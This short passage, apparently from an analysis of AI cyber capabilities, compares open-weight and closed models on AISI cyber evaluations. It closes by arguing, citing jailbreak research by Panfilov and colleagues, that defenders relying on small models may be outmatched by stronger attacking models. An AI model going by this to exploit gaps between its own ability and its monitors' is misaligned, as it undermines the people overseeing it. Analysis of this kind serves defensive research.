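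AISI reported no Zero Energy result for a small model, and open models are not necessarily small. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The strongest open model, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters. AISI expects open models to approach the Astra models' abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, but these open models may well be large too. If success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and defender, as Panfilov and colleagues found for jailbreaks, a defender using small models may be unable to compensate by running more of them.
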